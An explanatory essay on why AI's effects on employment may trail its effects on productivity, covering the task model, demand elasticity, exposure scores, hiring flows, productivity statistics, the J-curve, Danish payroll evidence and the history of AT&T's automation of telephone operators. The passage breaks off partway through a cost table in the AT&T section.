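# Why AI's effects on employment may come later than its effects on productivity, and what that means for policy

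## How a productivity gain turns into more jobs or fewer

Labor productivity is the output from an hour of work. Since 2022 artificial intelligence (AI) has raised it in many individual tasks, but total employment in the United States has shown little sign of a response. The evidence for both comes from *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). Support agents at a large call center became 15% more productive with an AI assistant, and programmers with a coding assistant finished their tasks 56% faster. Yet between 2022 and 2026 unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers whose occupations AI could affect most, and by 0.85 points among the fifth it could affect least. Employers did cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News'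 *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But unemployment fell to 4% that month, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), and a single weak month could have many causes.

Flat employment figures could mean that AI has little effect on the demand for workers, or that it has a large effect that has not appeared yet. Telling these cases apart requires following a productivity gain through a firm to see where it can stall.

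### From a capable model to a changed payroll

A model first has to do a task well enough, at a price an employer will pay. Employers then have to adopt it. According to *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that means dealing with company data spread across dozens of incompatible programs, changing who does what, and making someone responsible for the model's mistakes. Once the model is in use, staff finish some tasks faster, but the firm's output rises only if the rest of the process keeps up and customers want more. Higher output per hour then has to show up in the official productivity figures, which cover whole industries and economies. Meanwhile, managers work out how many people they want at the going wage, which economists call labor demand. Headcount changes last, when the firm hires more people, hires fewer, or lets some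 go.

Each step takes time, and the delays add up. Adoption alone is uneven enough that estimates of it differ. The Census Bureau's survey, which represents all US businesses, finds that about 20% of firms use AI. More than half the customers of Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, pay for AI tools, but SIEPR notes that Ramp's customers lean toward technology firms. Estimates also depend on what counts as adoption. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, an overview from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, asks whether a firm has adopted AI when someone uses it once or every day, and when 1% of the staff use it or 10%. Only regular use on work that matters to the firm can carry a productivity gain to the next step. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey, 80% of executives said their AI investments had not yet changed headcount or improved productivity.

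Job cuts can also come before productivity gains, because some employers cut staff to free up cash for AI investment. Others cite AI when they are undoing the over-hiring of the pandemic years. Layoffs that a company blames on AI are therefore weak evidence that a productivity gain has affected employment.

### The task model

Economists usually analyze how productivity affects labor demand with a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) treats production as a range of tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever is cheaper. A job is a bundle of these tasks. Automation moves some of them from people to machines, so the firm needs fewer hours of human work to produce the same output, which is called the displacement effect.

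A productivity effect works in the opposite direction. Production gets cheaper, prices fall, and customers buy more, so firms need more work done on the tasks that people still do. Lower prices also leave customers with more money for other things, and the firms that sell those things may hire. The last part of the model is the reinstatement effect, which comes from new tasks that people do better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that these tasks always raise labor demand.

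In the model, the total effect can be positive or negative, because displacement depends on how many tasks move to machines, while the productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the person. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker displaces as many people as a far better machine would, but it barely lowers prices. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so" technologies. In Tawil's stylized example, one employee watches over four checkout kiosks that replaced four cashiers. Output per worker goes up, but few shoppers buy more groceries because of it, so three jobs are lost.

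New work has appeared on a very large scale, but it need not arrive as fast as old tasks disappear. About 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940, according to Tawil, but that change took nearly eighty years. Acemoglu and Restrepo traced the slowdown in US employment growth over the three decades before their study to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement (the creation of new tasks for workers) and slower productivity growth.

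Much of the public disagreement about AI and jobs comes from different guesses about these steps. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades because AI's unreliability and slow organizational change will delay adoption. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects fast progress and record job growth, which implies strong productivity and reinstatement effects. The labor economist David Autor thinks such growth is possible but depends on how society chooses to use AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to advance quickly and doubts that new jobs will make up for those lost. He has said AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

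### A firm with 100 workers

The effect on jobs depends heavily on how customers respond, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a firm employs 100 people and wages are its only cost. AI takes over a share *a* of their tasks at no cost. Wages stay the same, and competition forces the firm to pass the whole saving on to customers.

Each unit of output now needs only (1 − *a*) times as much labor, so its price falls to (1 − *a*) times the old price. The response of customers depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If *e* is constant, sales grow to (1 − *a*)^(−*e*) times their old level. Multiplying labor per unit by units sold gives the new workforce:

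workers = 100 × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *a*)^(−*e*) = 100 × (1 − *a*)^(1 − *e*)

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), the economist James Bessen reached a more general form of this result. When efficiency rises by 1%, employment changes by (*e* − 1)%, where *e* is the price elasticity of demand. Employment therefore grows if *e* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. At exactly 1, customers spend the same total as before, all of it still goes to wages, and the firm can pay the same 100 people.

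The table sets *a* at 0.2, so AI does a fifth of the work. Its last column changes one assumption, explained below.

| Price elasticity of demand (*e*) | Output, if 100 before | Workers, if wages are the only cost | Workers, if wages are 60% of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 112 | 89 | 85 |
| 1 | 125 | 100 | 91 |
| 1.5 | 140 | 112 | 97 |

The same AI, doing the same fifth of the work, removes 11 jobs in one market and adds 12 in another.

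Real firms differ from this one in ways that mostly make the result worse for workers. They also pay for rent, materials and equipment. If wages are 60% of costs and other costs per unit stay the same, a 20% saving on labor cuts the price by only 12%. The smaller price cut raises sales less, so the workforce shrinks at all three elasticities. The firm would keep all 100 workers only if the elasticity were about 1.75 or higher. If the AI costs as much as the wages it saves, the price does not fall, and the firm ends up with 80 workers however strongly customers respond to price. The same can happen if a firm with little competition keeps the saving as profit.

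Checking a model's work makes both the job losses and the job gains smaller. Tawil points out that even when a model is right 99% of the time, people may still have to check everything it does. If checking takes a quarter of the time saved, the effective *a* is 0.15, and the figures of 89 and 112 in the table become 92 and 108.

The calculation leaves out new tasks and the jobs that appear elsewhere when customers spend what they save on other things, both of which would raise employment. Wages can also change, and if the remaining workers win higher pay, prices fall by less.

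It also treats one firm as the whole market. An early adopter can undercut its rivals and take their customers, so demand for its own product responds to price much more than demand for the industry's product does. The most encouraging evidence comes from individual firms that adopted new technology. Tawil cites research on Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 and increased their employment by 23%. SIEPR cites a Ramp study in which employment at firms that adopted AI grew by 10% over the next two years, mostly because of the heaviest spenders. Some of these jobs may have moved from competitors, and growing firms may be the most likely to buy new technology.

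Finally, the formula compares a starting point with an end point and has no term for the time between them. The firm can free up twenty people's worth of time as soon as the AI works, but price cuts and new customers take longer. Until then, the firm has to decide what to do with the spare time, and the elasticity doesn't determine that choice.

### Why the elasticity changes

Bessen's main evidence comes from cloth, steel and cars, where rapid automation accompanied decades of job growth and then decline. In US cotton textiles, output per hour rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as many hours of work at the end of the century as at the start. Production jobs in broadwoven textiles later fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, and jobs in primary steel fell from over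 500,000 to 100,000. Trade explains some of the loss, particularly since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of it to technology and changing demand.

He explains this by the different uses people have for the same good. A first set of clothes is worth a great deal to a buyer, and cloth for draperies is worth much less. While cloth is expensive, people buy it for only a few uses, so each price cut brings in many new purchases and demand is elastic. Once cloth is cheap, people already have nearly all they want, and a further price cut sells little more. The elasticity of demand falls below 1, and productivity growth that used to add jobs begins to remove them. Bessen (2019) concludes in a companion article, *Automation and Jobs*, that today's technologies may make some industries grow and others shrink, which would force many workers into new industries and occupations even without mass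 unemployment.

For AI, the open question is where services such as software, medicine and law sit on this curve. Autor thinks demand for health care, education and computer code is close to limitless. Tawil is less sure this is true of all professional services, and doubts that companies would become twice as litigious if legal services cost half as much. If wages were the only cost, sales would have to roughly double at half the price just to keep the same number of lawyers at work, and with other costs they would have to more than double. Bessen's estimates are for cloth, steel and cars, so they apply to legal advice only by analogy. But they are a reason for caution about short employment records, because an industry can add workers through decades of automation before it starts to shed them.

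### What AI exposure measures

The share *a* roughly corresponds to AI exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. Researchers typically break an occupation into tasks, rate each one against what AI can do, and add up the ratings. The best-known estimate comes from Eloundou and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, the Wharton School and the Centre for the Governance of AI, who counted a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes. According to Tawil, they found that GPT-4, together with software that developers had built or would probably build around it, could speed up more than half the tasks of over 46% of workers.

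Tawil treats estimates like this as an upper bound on what AI could automate. That bound holds only for the technology the researchers rated, GPT-4, which dates from 2023. SIEPR's unemployment comparison (0.77 and 0.85 points) sorts workers by scores published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If those scores put some occupations in the wrong group, they would blur any real difference between the groups.

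Chandar thinks the scores are better than their critics suggest, and cites work by Tomlinson and colleagues. They found that the ratings by Eloundou's team correlate very highly with how people in different occupations used Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025. However, researchers have to guess a user's occupation from the conversation.

Even an accurate exposure score measures only what AI could do, not whether employers use it, whether the law lets them, or whether it replaces a worker's effort or adds to it. The score also leaves out customers, so two occupations with identical exposure could end up on the 89 row and the 112 row of the table. And a single score for a whole occupation hides differences between its junior and senior workers, which matters because employment of young workers in exposed occupations has fallen behind that of their peers.

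### Hires and separations

The number of people employed at the end of a month equals the number at the start, plus hires, minus separations. Separations include quits, layoffs and discharges initiated by the employer, and a smaller group made up of retirements, deaths, departures due to disability, and transfers to another site of the same firm.

Hires and separations are both far larger than the change in employment they produce. US employers made 63.0 million hires in 2025 and recorded 62.8 million separations, including 38.0 million quits and 21.2 million layoffs and discharges, with 3.5 million others, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). Employment therefore grew by only about 0.2 million. With 1% fewer hires and the same separations, it would have shrunk by about 0.4 million.

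The comparison with 2024 shows that job growth can slow because hiring falls, even when departures don't rise. Hires fell by 1.5 million and total separations by only 251,000, so net job growth dropped by about 1.25 million. Layoffs rose by 1.2 million, but a 1.3 million fall in quits offset them. These totals are not enough to tell whether AI played any part, since higher interest rates or caution among employers would produce the same pattern.

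The US job market was similarly calm in autumn 2026. Employers hired 5.4 million people in October while 5.2 million left, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that the monthly layoff rate stayed at 1% of employment, close to a historic low. Job openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two of the fields where AI seems most likely to replace people. This suggests that employers in those fields are still looking for staff, although an opening shows only an intention to hire, and the overall hiring rate did not change.

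Because people leave all the time, a firm can shrink without dismissing anyone if it hires fewer people than it loses. It can also reassign workers within the same workplace, which doesn't appear in these statistics because the Bureau's *Data Definitions* excludes such transfers and promotions from both hires and separations. If the firm with 100 workers moves the twenty whose tasks AI has taken over to other work in the same building, its output per hour may change while its hires, quits and layoffs stay the same.

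## Whether AI's productivity gains have reached the statistics

Employment can lag behind productivity only if productivity has risen. Researchers have measured clear gains from AI on many individual tasks, while firms report much smaller gains across their whole business. Output per hour is growing well in the United States and Britain, but several factors other than AI could explain that.

### Single tasks

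The most reliable evidence comes from trials in which researchers allow an AI tool for a randomly chosen part of the work and withhold it for the rest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran one of the best-known trials of 2025 with experienced software developers. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, possibly because they were still learning the tools, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The same review cites an IBM study of 669 people that found uneven gains.

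Losses like the one METR found are the exception. Most studies of teams and firms find that AI helps, according to a review of recent research by Brookings, a think tank in Washington. These studies mostly tested tools well behind the best available, so they may understate what the models of late 2026 can do. They also covered early adopters, who may gain more than firms that start later.

In older trials, the gain depended heavily on the person and the task. The 15% average gain at the call center described earlier came mostly from new and less skilled agents, who resolved 30% more issues per hour. The most skilled agents gained nothing, and the quality of their answers fell slightly, according to SIEPR. AI note-taking saved doctors only a little time, and they still had to check for mistakes. In Kenya, less skilled entrepreneurs with an AI assistant earned lower revenues and profits than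 similar entrepreneurs without one, because they followed generic advice that didn't fit their business.

Even a large gain on one task adds little to an economy if the task is a small part of it. Economists often estimate the economy-wide productivity gain with Hulten's theorem, multiplying the cost saving on the affected tasks by those tasks' share of the economy. If AI cuts costs by 15% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, the estimated gain is 0.75%.

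Forecasts of AI's effect on US productivity vary widely. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) cites two. Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity (output relative to labor and capital together) by at most 0.66% over ten years. Briggs and Kodnani expect generative AI to add 1.5 percentage points per year to labor productivity growth for a decade.

A more direct estimate starts from the time workers save. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that AI saves 1.4% of all work hours, according to Equitable Growth's *What impact is artificial intelligence having on the U.S. labor market*. If workers had used all of that time to produce more, output per hour would have seen a one-time gain of about 1.4%. The estimate is from the early years of generative AI, and the savings have probably grown since.

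### What firms report

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of their firms used AI, 89% of the executives reported that it had no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. The average gain was 0.29%, a rough estimate because the executives chose among five broad answers and the researchers assigned a value to each.

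The same executives expected a productivity gain of 1.4% and a 0.7% cut in employment over the next three years. Their past forecasts of their own sales and staffing a year ahead were accurate, which is some reason to trust these numbers, but the effect of a new technology over three years is harder to predict.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, found a larger gain in a survey of 734 US finance executives in late 2025. Based on the changes in revenue and employment that each executive attributed to AI, they calculated that it added about 0.6% to revenue per worker in 2025. Executives expected gains of 1.6% at small firms and 2.4% at large ones in 2026.

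When Baslandze and colleagues asked firms directly about output per worker, the reported gains for 2025 were much higher, at about 1.7% for small firms and 2.1% for large ones. They think the difference reflects revenue that hasn't arrived yet and quality improvements that sales figures don't yet capture. METR's trial suggests another explanation, that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

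The source of the gain also matters for jobs. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, productivity gains were associated mainly with new products and better ways of reaching customers, and had no robust link to lower labor costs. A firm that earns more per worker because it sells more has no reason to cut staff. Revenue per worker can also rise because prices do, so it is an imperfect measure of output per hour.

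Company accounts show no clear effect so far. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares adoption with financial results at large US companies from 2016 to 2025 and finds no significant link with revenue per employee. Only 5.7% of the companies had adopted AI deeply by 2025, up from 1% in 2022, so an effect among them would be hard to detect.

For the firm with 100 workers, a gain of 0.6% frees about half of one person's time. However the firm uses that time, the change is too small to see on the payroll.

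### Official figures for the third quarter of 2026

The table compares the third quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025. Growth in output per hour is roughly output growth minus growth in hours.

| | Output | Hours worked | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (nonfarm businesses) | +2.6% | +0.2% | +2.4% |
| Britain (whole economy) | +2.0% | −0.5% | +2.5% |
| Euro area (whole economy) | +1.3% | +0.5% | about +0.8% |

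The US figure that drew attention was quarterly growth in output per hour, which reached an annualized rate of 4.9%, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020, according to *Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). That is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a full year, and the rise within the quarter was about 1.2%. BLS first estimated 3.6% and revised it up mainly because output turned out higher. Quarterly rates vary a lot, and the second quarter's was only 2.1%.

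US output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. Productivity growth has therefore returned to about its long-run average. The improvement can't all be due to generative AI, because the first three years of the period came before ChatGPT. Growth over the latest year was 2.4%, barely faster than the average since 2019.

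The industry figures don't show whether AI has raised productivity either. Output per hour in US manufacturing fell by 0.1% over the year, so the growth came from the rest of the economy, including the office work where people use AI most. But manufacturing productivity also barely grew between 2007 and 2019, so manufacturing was already lagging before generative AI.

Britain's Office for National Statistics used to measure working hours with a survey. *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* (Taylor, 2026) explains that people's answers increasingly overstated their hours, so the statistics understated productivity growth. A new method that combines several sources raised estimated growth between 2009 and 2019 from 0.7% to 1.3% a year. *UK national productivity trends* (Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen, 2026) reports that output per worker rose by 2.8% between the third quarter of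 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 according to payroll tax records, but by only 0.3% according to the survey. That difference is several times larger than the gain executives attributed to AI over three years.

Britain's 2.5% also looks less impressive over a longer period. According to McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, output per hour in Q3 2026 was 8.8% above its 2019 level. That is about 1.2% a year, no faster than in the decade before.

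Productivity growth is slower in the euro area, where output per hour rose by about 0.8% over the year, calculated from the growth of output and hours in Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% and employment stable in the euro area* (2026). If AI were already raising national productivity by a large amount, this slower growth would be surprising, since German firms in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues were nearly as likely to use AI as British ones (65% and 71%).

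### Other reasons for productivity to rise

An investment boom can raise output per hour before anyone works faster. Building a data center adds to national output as soon as construction starts, whether or not its customers ever use it productively. Investment in AI infrastructure reportedly accounted for half of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, according to Equitable Growth. National output per hour also rises if the companies that supply the boom earn a lot per hour of work, as chip designers do. These gains come from making AI, so they are little evidence of whether other firms have gained from using it.

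The business cycle has a similar effect. When demand weakens, firms keep more workers than they need because replacing them later is expensive. When orders return, the same workers produce more, so output per hour jumps without any new technology.

Weak hiring can also raise output per hour. US employers added only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter of 2026, and Mutikani (2026) writes in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that the surge in productivity could explain why. But weak hiring could also be causing the surge. If employers put off hiring because of high interest rates and meet their orders with existing staff, hours stay flat and output per hour rises. In Britain, the fall in hours accounts for a fifth of the growth in output per hour. Time should help to separate the two explanations, since overstretched staff can't keep up the pace forever, while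 a gain from AI should last after hiring recovers.

Economists try to isolate AI's contribution by first subtracting from labor productivity growth the effects of a more skilled workforce and of extra equipment and software per worker, which leaves growth in total factor productivity. Some also adjust for how hard people are working, which they estimate from changes in hours per worker. The remainder still includes improvements unrelated to AI, so economists compare firms or industries that use AI heavily with those that don't, before and after adoption.

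Comparing adopters with other firms at a single point in time would give a misleading picture of AI's effect on productivity. Yotzov and colleagues found that British firms with AI were larger, paid more and were more productive, but some of that advantage probably existed before they adopted it. Surveys avoid this problem by asking executives to estimate how much AI has contributed, but Brookings warns that companies under pressure to show results from AI have a reason to overstate its contribution.

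The survey results also give a rough estimate of AI's contribution to the national figures. A gain of 0.29% over three years is about 0.1 percentage points a year, which would be too small to detect in data that BLS can revise by more than a point within weeks. The 0.6% that Baslandze and colleagues found for 2025 would be a quarter of annual US productivity growth, if the executives were right and their firms were typical.

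### The productivity J-curve

AI's gains could also be larger than the statistics show. In 2021, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson made this argument about major new technologies and called it the productivity J-curve. Firms have to spend on training, software and new ways of working before they benefit from such a technology, and national accounts leave most of this spending out of investment.

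Suppose a firm with 100 workers produces 100 units a year and then adopts AI. For a year, ten people stop producing to clean up data, train colleagues and redesign how the work is done. The rest make 90 units. Hours haven't changed, so measured output per hour falls by 10%. But the ten workers' efforts will benefit the firm for years, and if statisticians valued that work at its cost, as they do with a new machine, total output would still be 100.

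The next year the redesign is finished, all 100 people are producing again, and with AI they make 115 units. Measured output per hour rises 28%, from 90 units to 115, although the true rise is 15%. Measured growth was too low during the redesign and is now too high. Total factor productivity is also overstated, because part of the extra output is a return on the redesign, which the statistics don't count as an asset. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, in the shape of a J.

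Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US total factor productivity in 2017 would have been 15.9% higher than reported if official statistics had counted this kind of investment related to computer hardware and software.

The J-curve is hard to use as evidence, because weak productivity figures are consistent with both a large gain on its way and no gain at all. One check is whether firms are making the hidden investment. Baslandze and colleagues found that the median small firm planned to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median large firm $258. Both amounts are less than a week's pay for most full-time workers and too small to conceal much, so a large hidden investment would have to consist mostly of staff time.

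Direct evidence of a dip comes from manufacturing. In a 2025 study of US Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021, Kristina McElheran and colleagues found that adopting industrial AI lowered productivity and profits at first, especially at older businesses. About a third of the loss at older plants came from abandoning structured ways of managing production. Businesses that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster later, but this finding covers only those that survived. The study covers AI built for factories before ChatGPT, so its results may not apply to chatbots in offices.

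It also complicates the idea that jobs respond last. The manufacturers cut staff during the dip, *before* the productivity gains arrived.

### Electricity and computers

Electric power is the classic example of a technology whose productivity gains took decades to arrive. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, according to the economic historian Paul David. Their share reached half about twenty years later, and manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s. Early on, many factories replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the same shafts and belts. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners arrange the machines around the flow of work and put up lighter, single-story buildings.

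Firms invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, but in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. According to SIEPR, the economic returns became measurable in the late 1990s, after firms had also paid for business software, retraining and reorganization.

Bick, Blandin and Deming found that generative AI entered workplaces faster than the personal computer had. Among the British firms surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues, the share using AI rose from 61% to 71% in less than a year. Cost is one reason for this rapid spread, because firms mostly subscribe to AI and don't have to buy machinery or rebuild anything to start using it.

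But buying an AI subscription is only equivalent to installing the single large motor in a factory. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Quick purchases let firms start reorganizing sooner, but reorganizing was the slow part with both electricity and computers.

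## How firms absorb saved time without changing headcount

Until a firm reorganizes its work, the time that AI saves is spread across its staff. Suppose AI saves each of the 100 workers in the earlier example two hours of a 40-hour week. Together they save 200 hours, the working time of five people, but each of them still has 38 hours of work. To cut five jobs, a manager would have to divide the 190 hours of work those five people still do among their 95 colleagues, giving each colleague two hours of a job they don't know.

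Typical savings are smaller than that. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated them at 1.4% of work hours, or about half an hour per person per week. In an office of ten, that adds up to less than six hours, or a seventh of one job. Managers may not know about the savings, since many people use AI at work without encouragement from their employer.

### Why tasks are hard to take out of a job

Splitting up work lets people specialize, but then someone has to pass on information and fit the pieces together. According to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), the boundaries of jobs reflect both the benefits of specializing and the drawbacks of separating tasks. The paper draws on a model by Garicano, Li and Wu that distinguishes weak bundles of tasks from strong ones. A clerk who types letters and files invoices has a weak bundle, so AI can take over the typing and leave a narrower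 job. A trial lawyer's tasks form a strong bundle because the lawyer learns what to ask the witness by reading the documents.

AI can also loosen these bundles. In another model, by Joshua Gans, firms may regroup tasks even if AI doesn't fully automate any of them, because AI makes it easier to pass on context. With a good automatic summary of a case, for example, one person can more easily start the work and another finish it.

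In many jobs, a single failed task also spoils the whole result. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook who follows most, but not all, of the steps of a recipe. Economists describe such work with Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies the quality of all the tasks together to get the value of the output, so the output is worth little if any one task is done very badly.

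*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Suppose a job has four tasks and AI does one of them as well as the worker did. If the extra time makes each of the other three 10% better, the value of the output rises by 33%, because the improvements multiply (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1). The employer has a good reason to keep the worker, whose pay may rise. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that AI exposure scores, which add up tasks one by one, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other. Their argument assumes that customers will pay for better work, which is less likely for a routine product. It also holds only while some task still needs a person.

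The time AI saves also depends on the order of the tasks. Suppose a job has six steps of ten minutes each and AI can do three of them. The worker spends six minutes checking the work each time the AI hands it back. If the three steps follow one another, the AI can do them in one run with one check, which saves 24 minutes out of 60. If they alternate with steps that only a person can do, the worker has to check three times and saves just 12 minutes. Both jobs have an exposure score of 50%. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, found in usage data that people use AI less in jobs where the steps it could do are spread out, and that AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the one next to it.

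### Faster steps and slower ones

Speeding up one step of a process raises output only until the next step reaches its limit. In scientific research, for example, AI is good at some steps, such as reading papers and writing drafts, but contributes little to others, such as growing cells. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages.

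*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Those who saved time with AI saved nearly seven hours a week on average and put most of it back into research. But Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years toward later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for about 25%.

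Checking the AI's output also takes up some of the saved time. Among scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For a scientist who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three-quarters.

How far the bottleneck moves depends on how easy the results are to check. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a protein and test it in a living system to learn whether a prediction about its function is right. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that in mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science, the whole process, from the first idea to the decisive check, can happen on a computer. Work of this kind has fewer slow steps that limit productivity gains. Elsewhere, the slow step may need more staff, as when a laboratory has more hypotheses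 than it can test and so has a reason to hire technicians.

The survey has limits. It recruited scientists through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users, and it relied on their own estimates of the time they saved. Google also has a commercial interest in the results because it sells AI models. Scientists have an endless supply of questions to work on, so they can always use the time they save. A payroll department has a fixed number of payslips to produce, so its staff may have less to turn to if AI helps them finish early.

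### What Danish payrolls show

The most detailed evidence on ordinary workplaces comes from *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), which linked Danish surveys about AI chatbots to monthly payroll records. Danish workers use AI about as much as Americans do, and Danish employers can hire and dismiss people about as cheaply, so any effect on jobs should appear there as early as almost anywhere else.

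In late 2024, the researchers invited 115,000 people to take a survey, and about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces gave complete answers. All of them worked in one of 11 occupations with high AI exposure, including teaching, software development, IT support, law, accounting, journalism and office clerical work. A similar survey in late 2023 identified people who had started using AI early.

Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users in the same occupation. They also compared workplaces that encouraged AI use, which employed about 43% of the workers surveyed, with workplaces that didn't. In each case they measured how the gap between the two groups changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any gap that existed before the release. This mattered because chatbot users whose employers encouraged AI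 use earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but they had also earned more before ChatGPT.

Once they took that into account, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours. Their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%, up or down, two years after the release of ChatGPT. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged AI also did not change relative to other workplaces, within the same 2% margin. The results were no different for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day, or at workplaces that also bought a company chatbot and trained their staff to use it. Employment of early-career workers did fall in several of the 11 occupations, but workplaces that encouraged AI did not drive the decline.

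People had changed how they spent their time. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 30% spent more time on the task they had sped up, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure (people could give more than one answer).

Some users also took on tasks that hadn't existed before, about 8% where the employer had done nothing to promote AI and about 17% where the employer had encouraged it, provided a chatbot or offered training. Workers described drafting marketing copy with AI, fine-tuning coding assistants and writing rules for AI use. About 35% of the new AI-related work was reviewing AI output or handling ethics and compliance, and another 26% was integrating AI into the workplace.

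Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect consists of new tasks, but in Denmark not all of the new tasks added to output. Many teachers reported that they now had to detect homework written by AI, and 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot had extra work because of AI. Detecting AI homework takes teachers' time without teaching students anything more.

The one change in the payroll records was that chatbot users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation since ChatGPT's release, especially IT support. Users who switched occupations saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. People often switch jobs for higher pay, so not all of that difference can be attributed to AI, but the finding shows that the method can detect a change when there is one.

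The payroll data end in December 2024, so they don't cover the effects of later, much more capable models or the wide use of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. A chatbot helps a worker do part of a job faster, whereas an agent can take over a whole run of steps, which is how the six-step example produced its larger saving. Two years may also have been too short for effects to appear at employers that only began promoting AI in 2024.

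Comparing adopters with other firms also can't detect an effect that is the same in both groups. If firms that weren't using AI yet stopped hiring because they expected to use it soon, the two groups would look the same even though AI had reduced employment. Humlum and Vestergaard think such effects were small, partly because the 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of all hours worked and earnings in Denmark. But they mention hiring freezes in anticipation of AI as one possible reason for the fall in early-career jobs.

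### Why AT&T took 89 years to replace its operators

In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a machine that could connect telephone calls without an operator. AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, opened its first dial service in 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and replaced its last local operators in 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California. AT&T was the largest firm in the country and made its own equipment, so lack of money or expertise can't explain the delay.

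Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, found that much of the early delay arose because so many other parts of the business depended on operators. Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who didn't know a number. AT&T had designed its telephones, directories and switchboards around them. In large cities, telephone numbers also began with the name of an exchange, which callers could say to an operator but couldn't dial. AT&T solved this by printing letters next to the digits on the dial, so that callers could spell the start of the name.

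AT&T also had to install new equipment at each exchange, sometimes in a new building, and teach customers to dial. Because the machines replaced wages with capital costs, the company needed regulators to approve new prices. Even after it had a routine for this, preparing an exchange took two to three years.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a model to show why a firm in this position may go a long time without automating at all. Each activity in the model combines the central task, here call switching, with a task of its own, such as billing. Suppose an activity costs $1 before any savings. Automating either task saves 10 cents, and using the same method for both, whether manual or automatic, saves 15 cents because the tasks then fit together.

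| Call switching | Billing | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | By hand | $0.85 |
| By machine | By hand | $0.90 |
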